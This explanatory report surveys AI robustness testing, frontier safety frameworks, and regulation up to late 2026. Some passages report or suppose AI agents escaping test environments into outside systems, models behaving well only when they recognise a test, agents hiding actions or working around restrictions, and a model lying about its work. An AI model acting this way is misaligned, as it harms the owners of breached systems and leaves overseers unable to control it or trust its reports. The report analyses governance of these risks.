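| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Businesses that develop or supply AI | 10²⁶ training operations, or a listed high-impact use | Manage risks and protect users; human oversight for high-impact uses | Reports to the ministry or retained documents | Orders; fines up to 30 million won after the grace period |
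| China: AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Developers, providers and users | Development or use of AI | None required; advice to grade risks and apply matching measures | None prescribed | None |
| China: generative AI rules | Providers of public services | A service for the public in mainland China | Improve accuracy; pass an assessment and register if the service could sway opinion | Assessment results and registration | Orders to correct; suspension; penalties under other laws |
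| India: November 2025 guidelines | Organisations that develop or use AI | The organisation's own choice | None required; advice to reduce risks and report incidents | Voluntary reports | None; general law may apply |

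## How robustness and safety are tested against a principle

Before a test can show that a system is "robust", someone has to decide what conditions the system should work in, what to measure, how good the result must be, how many cases to try, and how to judge a borderline result. Most principle sets leave all five decisions to the organisation that follows them.

Consider an invented example. A company sells a program that sorts chest X-rays into "urgent" and "routine", so that radiologists read the urgent ones first. It sorts 95% of test images correctly. On images from a new scanner it scores 88%, and when someone makes small changes to the images to mislead it, it scores 61%. The company might settle the details of a test for the new scanner like this:

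- **Operating range:** chest X-rays of adults, from the old or the new scanner.
- **Metric:** the drop in accuracy from the old scanner to the new one.
- **Threshold:** eight percentage points.
- **Sample size:** 1,000 images from each scanner.
- **Decision rule:** the program passes if the measured drop is below the threshold.

The measured drop is seven points, so the program passes, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 4.6 to 9.4 points. The program would fail a stricter rule that required the whole interval to be below eight points. If the company tested 10,000 images from each scanner and got the same scores, the interval would shrink to between 6.2 and 7.8 points, and the program would pass under either rule.

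The operating range can matter even more. If the company had listed only the old scanner, the 88% would not count against the program. A useful range is specific enough for a buyer to check. A face detection example in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) gives a minimum face size of 40 by 40 pixels, requires more than 70% of the face to be visible, and notes the camera angles at which performance gets worse.

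### Four measures

| Measure | Formula | X-ray program |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | accuracy in normal conditions − accuracy in changed conditions | 95% − 88% = 7 points |
| Adversarial accuracy | images sorted correctly under every allowed change ÷ all images | 61% at most |
| Attack success rate | correctly sorted images that the attack turns wrong ÷ correctly sorted images | (95 − 61) ÷ 95 = 36% |
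| Failure rate, with its 95% upper bound | k ÷ n for k failures in n trials; if k = 0, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3 ÷ n | No urgent case missed out of 50: 0%, but possibly as high as 5.8% |

If a tester sees k failures, the upper bound is the failure rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing k or fewer.

Adversarial accuracy depends on how large a change the tester allows. A typical limit keeps each pixel within a few shades of grey of its original value. AI Verify's boundary attack has no such limit.

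Even with a strict limit, testers can't try every change. If each pixel in a million-pixel image can get one shade lighter, get one shade darker or stay the same, there are 3^1,000,000 possible versions. Testers therefore use a program that searches for harmful changes. The 61% is the accuracy against one such search, and a better search might lower it.

Accuracy can also hide the errors that matter most. If 50 of the 1,000 test images are urgent, a program that labels every image "routine" scores 95% and misses every collapsed lung. A program that finds all 50 urgent cases but raises 50 false alarms also scores 95%. ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021) lists measures that distinguish the two programs, such as the true positive rate, which is the share of urgent images labeled urgent. This rate is 0% for the first program and 100% for the second.

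### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

The 2021 report and the 2023 standard are parts 1 and 2 of ISO/IEC 24029, a series on testing the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 is an overview and sets no requirements. It describes a six-step procedure: state the goals, plan the tests, run them, analyse the outcome, interpret it, and decide whether the system has met the goals. If it hasn't, the tester returns to an earlier step and may change the metrics. That is sensible during development, but a supplier could keep changing metrics until its product passes, so a buyer should ask about the failed attempts too.

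Part 1 divides the methods into three kinds. Statistical methods measure performance on a set of data, as in the test of the new scanner. Empirical methods rely on observation and expert judgement, for example in a field trial where radiologists use the program for a month. Formal methods use mathematical proof.

Part 2 covers formal methods. The tester describes the network as a mathematical function, states a requirement, and uses software to look for a proof. One requirement might be that the network gives the same answer when someone rotates a particular X-ray by up to five degrees. The result is a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. A proof covers every rotation in that range, but only for that X-ray.

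Proving something about all possible inputs is harder, because someone has to define which inputs are valid. According to ISO/IEC, this is feasible for systems such as aircraft collision avoidance, where each input has a meaning. A single pixel in an X-ray has no such meaning. Formal methods can also be difficult to apply to large networks. They often prove stability, meaning that the answer doesn't change, but a program that labels everything "routine" is stable even when that label is wrong.

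Part 3, on statistical methods, comes closest to a pass-or-fail test. It is still a draft, and ISO/IEC closed the vote on it on 28 April 2026. Under the draft, an organisation must set and justify a threshold before assessing a system. The system counts as robust in a particular respect if its result is below that threshold. Depending on the method, the result is the drop in accuracy, the share of failed tests or the estimated probability of failure.

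The ISO/IEC draft leaves the values of these thresholds to the organisation, which should consider the task, the context and good practice. An organisation that sets no threshold at the start can set one during development, after measuring the system's baseline performance. The X-ray company might therefore already know about the seven-point drop when it chooses a limit of eight points.

The draft sets stricter procedural requirements. The organisation must document the operating range, the kinds of disturbance it expects and the choice of test data. It must test disturbances both separately and in meaningful combinations, such as a new scanner and a patient who moved. While the program is in use, the organisation must regularly collect new data and apply the same thresholds, more often if the risk is high. The draft also recommends another check when the program is moved to cheaper hardware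 that calculates less precisely, because this can make it less robust.

ISO/IEC also accepts that a system can rely on people for some of its robustness. For example, the X-ray program could detect that an image comes from an unfamiliar scanner and pass it to a radiologist without sorting it. The tester would then measure how often the program detects such images.

### Four readings of the same results

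The table shows how the supplier could defend the X-ray program under four texts, and how a critic could fault it.

| Text | Defence | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | The supplier tells hospitals the error rates, and radiologists take over if the program fails | A reliable system should work in a range of situations, and 61% shows little resistance to attack |
| OECD principle 1.4 | Radiologists still read every image, so a mistake only causes a delay and the risk is reasonable | A new scanner is a foreseeable condition, and a delay can kill someone with a collapsed lung |
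| NIST framework | The seven-point drop is within the risk tolerance that the organisation wrote down | The organisation chose the tolerance itself, and overall accuracy doesn't separate missed cases from false alarms |
| Article 15 of the AI Act | The instructions state the accuracy on each scanner, and the hospital's closed network makes an attack unlikely | One error in eight images is not an "appropriate level" for emergencies |

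These disagreements are mostly about what the numbers mean for patients. The seven-point drop more than doubles the share of wrongly sorted images, from 5% to 12%. Whether that is acceptable depends on how long a wrongly sorted patient waits, which none of the three percentages measures. A mistake may do little harm in a hospital where radiologists read every X-ray within 20 minutes, but it could be fatal where routine images wait until Monday.

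Article 15, due to apply to many medical devices from August 2028, sets separate duties for the problems behind the two low scores. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) classifies a new X-ray machine as a robustness issue under paragraph 4 and deliberate changes to the images as a cybersecurity issue under paragraph 5. The 88% therefore falls under the duty to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and the 61% under the duty to resist attackers.

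Paragraph 1, as given on the European Commission's page, requires a high-risk system to "perform consistently" throughout its life, which may give the critic a better argument. If a hospital replaces its scanner in the third year and the program's accuracy falls from 95% to 88%, the program has arguably not performed consistently. The supplier could reply that the new scanner was never part of the intended use.

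The 61% matters most if outsiders can supply images. Someone who wants to attack a program on a closed hospital network has to break into the network first. But if patients can upload X-rays from another clinic, one of them could alter an image to jump the queue.

The figures would clearly fail only against a stricter limit set in advance, such as a maximum drop of five points, and none of the four texts sets one.

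### Trade-offs with accuracy and fairness

The conflict between accuracy and robustness that NIST warns of also arises when a supplier trains a model on altered images to raise its adversarial accuracy. Part 1 of ISO/IEC 24029 cautions that such measures work only to a certain degree. Suppose this training raises the X-ray program's accuracy under attack from 61% to 80% but lowers its ordinary accuracy from 95% to 91%. A hospital group that takes 100,000 X-rays a year would have 4,000 more of them misclassified, in return for protection against an attack that may never happen. A principle that calls for both accuracy and robustness doesn't settle whether that is a good exchange.

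Robustness can also conflict with fairness. Suppose one patient in ten has a pacemaker or another metal implant, and the program is 88% accurate on the new scanner both for these patients and for everyone else. The supplier retrains it, and accuracy rises to 93% for patients without implants but falls to 70% for those with them. Overall accuracy on the new scanner is now 90.7%. If accuracy on the old scanner is still 95%, the drop between scanners has shrunk from 7 points to 4.3. By that measure the program is more robust, although it has become much worse for patients with implants.

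In *Adapting SQuaRE for Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kuwajima and Ishikawa (2019) compared the EU guidelines with SQuaRE, a family of software quality standards. Several SQuaRE measures count how many of a program's specified functions work. This suits a payroll program, which has separate functions for overtime and tax, but not an image model, which learns one large function from its data. Kuwajima and Ishikawa therefore recommend dividing the data into meaningful groups with the help of experts in the field, testing each group separately, and stating how uncertain each result is. For software that detects pedestrians, the groups could be types of pedestrian in different weather.

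Results are less certain for smaller groups. If 100 of the 1,000 test images show implants and the program sorts 70 of them correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on implants runs from about 60% to 78%. A supplier that wants to compare many groups needs far more images, and some conditions are so rare that no hospital has enough.

A model's score can also change when only the mix of groups changes. In an example from ISO/IEC, the intended users of a speech recognition system are half men and half women. If 80% of the actual users are men, and the system is more accurate for one sex than the other, its overall accuracy will differ from the tested figure.

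### Failures too rare to find

Some failures are unacceptable even if they are very rare. Suppose the X-ray program could attach a result to the wrong patient. The supplier runs 3,000 X-rays through it and finds no mix-ups.

If the chance of a mix-up is p for each image, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 independent trials is (1 − p)^3000. A program with a 0.1% failure rate would therefore complete the test without a mix-up about 5% of the time. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%, so the result is consistent with anything from zero to about 1,000 mix-ups in a million X-rays. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. If the supplier found one mix-up in the 3,000 trials, the bound would rise to 0.16%.

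The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble later use. If the program confuses patients only when two have the same name and date of birth, and the test images include no such pair, the supplier could run ten million images and never see the fault. The bound doesn't apply to attackers either, because they look for inputs on which the program fails.

For rare failures, a supplier needs evidence besides test scores. The supplier could design the program to compare the patient number on the image with the one on the report and stop if they differ. An engineer can check that design directly, and the hospital can record how often the program stops.

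### Right once and right every time

Small error rates also add up when a system carries out many steps. Suppose a hospital's AI agent arranges follow-up care in 50 steps, which include reading reports, finding appointments, checking for allergies and writing to patients. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, and errors are independent, it will complete all 50 without an error about 60% of the time (0.99^50). At 99.9% per step, the figure is 95%. An agent that corrects its own mistakes will succeed more often than this. Errors may also cluster, so that the agent nearly always fails at checking allergies and almost never at anything else.

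*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently models answer easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. The Google team asked each of 18 models every question six times.

For each question, Kelly and colleagues calculated the chance that four answers picked at random from the six would all be right. If c of the six answers are right, that chance is C(c,4) ÷ C(6,4), where C(c,4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from c. A model that is right all six times scores 1, but one that is right five times scores 5/15, or a third. The family's score is the product of its four questions' scores, and it estimates the chance of getting all 16 answers right, four per question.

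The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their average family score was only 86%. Small differences between models also became large on the family score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try, but 29.4 points behind on this measure.

GPT-6.2 Astra mostly failed the same few questions every time, so its family score was 92.4%. If its errors had been spread at random, its single-try score of 97.8% would have given a family score of about 70%. Repeated failures are easier to handle than random ones because a company that finds them can avoid using the model for those tasks. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the family score came from questions that a model always got wrong, and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

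The family score combines two properties that appear in principle sets. Answering the same question correctly every time is close to what the EU guidelines call reproducibility, and answering its variants correctly is a form of robustness. A model can lack either one, so a buyer would need a separate result for each to know what to fix.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the 86% is not an error rate for everyday use. People answered 91% of the original questions correctly, but each person tried a question only once and none saw the variants, so the results don't show that people are more consistent than models.

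The exam shows that success on hard tasks is poor evidence of success on easy ones. People made the most mistakes on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved, while the models had trouble counting objects, which people found easy. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and more time to reason helped the models much less with pictures than with mathematics. For Gemini 4 Carbon, more reasoning added 42 points to the family score in mathematics and only 3 in vision. A company that builds an X-ray program on a general-purpose model therefore can't rely on the model's results in difficult text exams and has to test it on X-rays.

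Even on this one exam, a supplier could cite any of three accurate figures under a principle of "reliable" AI, unless the principle or the customer specifies which one to report. GPT-6.2 Astra answered at least one question correctly in 100% of the families, got 97.8% of questions right on a single try, and scored 92.4% when it had to be right every time.

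## Principles and commitments for the most capable models

The older principle sets work best for products with one job, which the supplier can test under known conditions. The developer of a general-purpose model can't test it this way, because users may ask the same model to translate a lease, plan a school timetable and look for security holes in a bank's software.

Robustness also does little to protect against a dangerous capability, because a model can reliably teach amateurs to shut down a water company's pumps without malfunctioning.

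The older sets fit agents even less well, because agents choose their own steps. ALTAI has one question about systems that find unusual ways to score well, and the OECD added "undesired behaviour" in 2024, but neither covers an agent that hides what it is doing or works around a restriction to finish a task. The older sets also treat testing as the safe stage before use, but tests themselves caused harm in the summer of 2026, when agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and into other organisations' computer systems.

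### The Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments

The G7 countries published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima code, in October 2023. Its 11 actions build on the OECD principles. The first is to identify, evaluate and reduce risks before and during deployment, partly through independent outside testing. The code names risks that the older sets leave out, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Other actions cover misuse after release, sharing information about incidents, and protecting a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone who steals them run the model. The code doesn't specify a test result that should stop a launch.

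In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework for the code. Developers answer a seven-part questionnaire, and the OECD publishes the answers without checking their accuracy. Twenty organisations took part in the first round. A customer can now compare what two developers write about red-teaming, though they may not mean the same thing by it. One developer's red team might be two employees working for an afternoon, while another's might be a group of outside specialists with full access for two months. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George et al., 2025) collected 831 safety measures from 13 documents and found that different people used "red teaming" and "risk management" to mean different actions.

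In July 2023, American companies promised to red-team their models. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limited the promises about particular models to generative models more powerful overall than any released at the time, including GPT-4. The companies intended to keep these promises until regulations covered the same issues.

Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, with thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless the company reduced it. The signatories commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold. NIST's 2023 framework also advises organisations to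 stop when a risk is unacceptable, but no company has to sign it. Under the Seoul text, the companies choose which risks to cover and where to set each threshold, and they may consult their governments.

### How a capability threshold works

The Seoul commitments, the EU's Code of Practice and most company frameworks rely on the same rule. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before it goes on. A developer worried about attacks on electricity grids might apply the rule like this, with invented figures:

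1. **Name a severe risk.** The developer describes how the harm would happen. Here, someone with little training uses the model to cut off a region's power.
2. **Set a capability threshold.** The developer decides what the model would have to be able to do for this to be realistic, and chooses a measurable sign of it. The threshold might be breaking into at least 5 of 20 practice networks without human help.
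3. **Test for it.** Engineers switch off the model's refusals and give it good tools, because a model that politely declines to attack a network may still know how. They repeat the test as training continues.
4. **Apply safeguards or hold back.** If the model reaches the threshold, the developer blocks requests for attacks, watches for suspicious accounts and protects the weights from theft. It then tests the safeguards. If they don't work well enough, it doesn't release the model, and for the gravest risks it stops training.

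This rule suits a general-purpose model because the developer doesn't have to predict every use, only the few that could cause a disaster. But the results need interpretation. If the model breaks into 3 of the 20 networks, its success rate is 15%, below the 25% threshold, but the 95% upper bound on that rate is 34%. The practice networks may also be easier or harder to break into than a real power company's.

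Misalignment is harder to test for than hacking ability. Testers can see whether a model gets into a network, but a model with goals of its own might behave well during a test because it recognises that it is being tested.

Ordinary unreliability doesn't cross any of these thresholds. A model that gives slightly wrong drug doses to thousands of patients could pass every test for weapons and hacking, so a hospital would still need the older principles, or legal requirements such as the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. In threshold frameworks, robustness matters mainly for the safeguards. If a filter blocks a request for help with an attack in English but allows it in Welsh, it isn't robust, and the developer can't rely on it to justify a release.

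### The EU's rules and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act has imposed separate duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The heaviest apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm of a kind specific to the most capable models. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with the same maximum fines as for high-risk systems.

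The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) opens with principles such as proportionality and precaution, much like older principle sets, then adds ten commitments with detailed measures. Signatories must always consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model.

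A signatory writes a framework that divides each risk into tiers, justifies which tiers it will accept, and describes the safeguards each tier would need. It also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. This forecast gives the company a reason to start work on safeguards before it has a model that needs them.

The signatory must confirm its framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. It must review the framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if, for example, a serious incident or near miss involving its own model or another company's similar model suggests that its models' risks are no longer acceptable. Before each launch, the signatory must identify and analyse the risks and decide whether they are acceptable. If they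 aren't, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. The public sees much less than the AI Office does, because companies publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), the Code turns the Act's high-level requirements into concrete standards. It does so for procedure, but each company still chooses how much risk to accept. METR (2025), a research group that tests models for dangerous capabilities, published a template based mainly on the Code. The template contains example wording and placeholders, so two companies could use it and still set very different limits.

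OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act. Following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act and, unlike following a harmonised standard, doesn't create a presumption of conformity.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page text. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which includes xAI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

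- **Internal controls** monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that models don't hack into systems or access them in unintended ways.
- **An internal team** checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
- **An external auditor or evaluator** assesses the controls independently.
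- **A committee of independent board members** receives reports from all of them.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described it as "a start", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

It had no dates until 3 December, when the companies and the government agreed on some. By 31 December 2026, each company should have an internal team, an external auditor and a published timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. According to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies also "will aim to" hold the first board review by the same date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs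 will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

A company must hire its auditor a month before it needs to have any minimum standards for the auditor to check. The company also writes those standards itself, so an auditor could confirm that a monitoring system catches 90% of a model's attempts to leave its test environment, as the standards require, without considering whether 90% is enough.

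| Text | Severe risks it names | Threshold | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code, 2023 | Weapons, hacking, self-copying models and others | None | Companies report on themselves through the OECD | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Left to each company | Set by each company | Each company explains how it involves outsiders | None |
| Code of Practice, safety chapter, 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | Risk tiers set by each company in advance | Outside evaluators, with exceptions; AI Office | Fines for breaking the AI Act |
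| White House accord, 2026 | Cyber, biological and chemical risks; unintended access to systems | None | Auditor hired by the company; board committee | None |

### Company principles and company safety frameworks

Google's 2018 principles had seven aims and a list of things the company would not do. One aim, "be built and tested for safety", resembles the government clauses and is just as hard to violate. The list of prohibitions was far more definite. Google would not design AI for weapons, surveillance that broke international norms, uses that contravened international law and human rights, or technology likely to cause overall harm. A contract for a weapons guidance system, for example, would have been evidence that Google had broken its commitment.

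In February 2025 Google replaced both lists with three headings, on bold innovation, responsible development and collaboration. The new text drops the bans on weapons and surveillance. It refers to human oversight, testing and "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", which leave much more room to argue about whether a particular contract is acceptable.

On the same day, Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, published a more detailed version of its Frontier Safety Framework. Google thus became less specific about the permitted users and uses of its AI, but more specific about the level of capability at which its most capable models need extra protection. Google's principles apply to a photo search as well as to its best model, while the framework applies only to models that might reach a threshold for dangerous capabilities.

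The frameworks of the three leading American developers have much in common:

- **Google DeepMind** calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". They cover misuse for weapons and cyberattacks, AI that speeds up AI research, and, since September 2025, harmful manipulation. The framework also has a section on models that might resist human control.
- **OpenAI's** Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release. At the "Critical" level, it needs them during development too.
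- **Anthropic's** Responsible Scaling Policy dates from September 2023 and originally modelled its levels of protection on those of biological laboratories. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote it to separate what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and added regular risk reports.

Company frameworks of this kind scored highest on alignment in Franklin's comparison of 21 instruments. They also connect a test result to a decision, which a principle such as "be built and tested for safety" doesn't do.

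An internal standard can also stop a release for a reason other than dangerous capability. Suppose a developer finds, a month before launch, that its new model is below every hacking threshold but often lies to users about what it has done. If the developer's standard limits how often a model may deceive people, the developer has to shelve the model, even if that is expensive.

But the same company wrote the standard, ran the tests and decides whether to release the model. Another company with the same results might release its model with a warning, and no principle set would prevent that.

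### Agents that left their test environments

In August 2026, the European Commission took its first step under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models by sending more than 30 companies questions about safety, security and training (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about the summer's incidents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission wanted to know, among other things, whether advanced models run in environments they cannot break out of.

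*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations of both companies could open in December 2026 or slip to January. The European Commission has confirmed only that it sent requests and is assessing the replies.

The AI Act may not apply to these incidents, a question that Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised in October. The Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape during development as putting an agent into service. An unnamed Commission official replied that the AI Office won't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the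 EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays both comments and the Commission's comparison to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

Scannell's reading fits the wording better, because a company puts a model on the market deliberately, while an escape is something it fails to prevent. The Commission's reading fits the law's purpose, because the victim of a break-in suffers the same damage whether or not the model was on sale. The Act's preamble, which isn't binding, gives the Commission some support by stating that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

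The Commission may have two other arguments. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reads the exemption as ending once a model is deployed, even inside the company. If staff were already using a model for their daily work, the exemption might no longer cover it, though Apollo Research acknowledges that the rules on internal use are uncertain. Stanciuc also cites people familiar with the matter who say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

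The voluntary texts cover a model's escape from a test more clearly than the law does. Signatories of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, including OpenAI and Anthropic, recognise that they should assess and reduce systemic risks during development, even before a model reaches the market. The White House accord also covers unintended access to other people's systems, and its controls should operate during training. Neither text has its own fine, so an escape might breach both commitments without breaking any law.

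### When companies set their own limits

A developer that uses capability thresholds usually decides how much risk is acceptable, designs the tests and judges the results. It also loses money if its model fails those tests. Critics object that this gives the company an incentive to set a lenient limit, or to find fault with a test when a rival is about to launch.

One reply is that the company has to commit before it knows the result. CSET observes that providers following the EU's Code choose their own risk tolerance, but because they define measurable criteria in advance, they can't simply relax them when a launch approaches. This makes a bad result harder to excuse. In the electricity grid example, a developer that had written down "5 of 20 networks" would have to explain why it released a model that broke into seven.

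A company can still change its criteria between models. Anthropic's 2026 policy omits the company's earlier promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Both companies argue, in effect, that stopping alone would do little good if others carried on. The Code requires a company to record and explain each change to its framework and give the AI Office the new version, so at least one regulator would notice a weaker limit.

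Outside audits are another possible remedy. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk et al., 2024) surveyed experts about measures for reducing these risks. Depending on the risk, between 62% and 87% agreed that independent audits before release would be effective, and 98% considered them technically feasible. Agreement was slightly higher for incident reporting and sharing security information, at 70% to 91%. These are opinions about what would work, and they assume auditors have proper access. An auditor who only checks whether a company followed its own framework can find violations of the framework but not weaknesses in it.

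Governments could do more of the testing themselves. In May 2026 the US government signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). The European Commission plans an EU evaluation centre that should start work in 2027. For now, official capacity is small. Before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández of the news service Agence Europe.

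A shortage of public testers is a reason to let companies run the tests, but a government could still set the limit. Aviation works roughly this way. Regulators require that a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems be extremely improbable, usually taken to mean about one in a billion flight hours, and manufacturers must provide the evidence. There is no accepted method yet for converting a result such as "3 of 20 practice networks" into the probability of a blackout, so a regulator that copied the aviation rule could not reliably check whether a model met the limit.

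## Whether principles change what developers do

An engineer who tests a model on blurred photographs may be following a principle or reacting to a customer complaint. To tell which, researchers need to compare similar people with and without the principles, and they rarely do. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies of how companies practise responsible AI. Interviews were the main method in 106, and only two included a controlled experiment.

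### Experiments with a code of ethics

The best-known experiment tested a general code for computing professionals, not a set of AI principles. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) examined whether the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) code of ethics works as a basis for ethical decisions, as the ACM intends. The participants were 63 software engineering students and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience.

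The students and professionals in the study imagined having just joined a company as a lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture and saw a short version of it, with a link to the full text. The rest read only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then chose one of two actions, or "unsure", in each of 11 short scenarios. Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to the choices of either group in any scenario.

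Two of the scenarios resembled real scandals. In one, Volkswagen's software cheated on emissions tests. In the other, an engineer took self-driving car code home from Waymo and later went to work for Uber.

| Choice | Participants | With the code | Without the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write software that evades a test | Professionals | 21 of 49 (43%) | 21 of 56 (38%) |
| Write software that evades a test | Students | 5 of 29 (17%) | 7 of 34 (21%) |
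| Take company data home on a personal drive | Professionals | 5 of 49 (10%) | 6 of 56 (11%) |
| Take company data home on a personal drive | Students | 0 of 29 (0%) | 1 of 34 (3%) |

The experiment could have missed a modest effect. With 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other, it had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of around 27 percentage points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. In a scenario about the responsibility to report a problem, 71% of professionals with the code chose the first option, against 59% of those without it. Students showed a similar gap, 79% against 68%. A gap of that size could easily arise by chance in one of 11 scenarios, but it could also be a small real effect.

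The experiment compared a detailed code with a vague ethical assurance, rather than with no ethical message at all. It also measured only what people said they would do. McNamara and colleagues had first tried asking about real decisions, but interviewees were reluctant to discuss their own.

Nineteen students mentioned recognising the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them chose to write the test-evading software. Students who follow the news may be more cautious, or a memorable case may influence developers more than a general rule does.

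In a later trial, Kluge Corrêa, William Santos and colleagues (2025, *Codes of ethics in IT*) randomly assigned 225 IT students and professionals to see or not see a multimedia version of the ACM code, then gave them ethical dilemmas and questions about their own morals. The code had no measurable effect on their answers, the same result as in the earlier, smaller trial. Kluge Corrêa and colleagues describe their method as passive and suggest testing more active ones.

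Neither experiment tested what happens when a company trains its staff, sets an error limit and delays products that exceed it. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses the 2018 experiment in a general critique of ethics as a way to govern AI, but the result supports only the narrower conclusion that reading a code once does little. That conclusion may not hold in every field, because several earlier experiments outside software development found that people who had a code made fewer unethical decisions, while others found no effect.

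### What practitioners report

For *AI Ethics Principles in Practice*, Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 scientists and engineers in early 2021 at CSIRO, the Australian science agency that later developed the question bank. Participants received a summary of Australia's eight principles beforehand and discussed the three or four most relevant to their work, then others. Reliability and safety came up in 19 interviews, transparency in 18 and privacy in 17, but fairness in only 10 and human-centred values in 3.

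The participants connected reliability to training data. A model trained on too few examples can give strange results in unusual cases, and in genomics a single extra sample can be slow and expensive to obtain. Engineers would worry about this even without published principles. One participant described splitting genetic data across several machines because it's faster, though it also helps protect privacy. The interviews therefore show which principles match these engineers' existing work, but not which ones change it. The participants were also volunteers from one research organisation, so commercial developers may have different priorities.

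The studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed suggest that practice has changed. Before 2022, many developers had never used a toolkit for testing fairness. Studies since 2023 describe routine tests, specialist jobs and companies that build the NIST framework into their procedures. In one of the few studies that followed the same people over time, 26 practitioners interviewed in 2020 and again in 2023 thought their field had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

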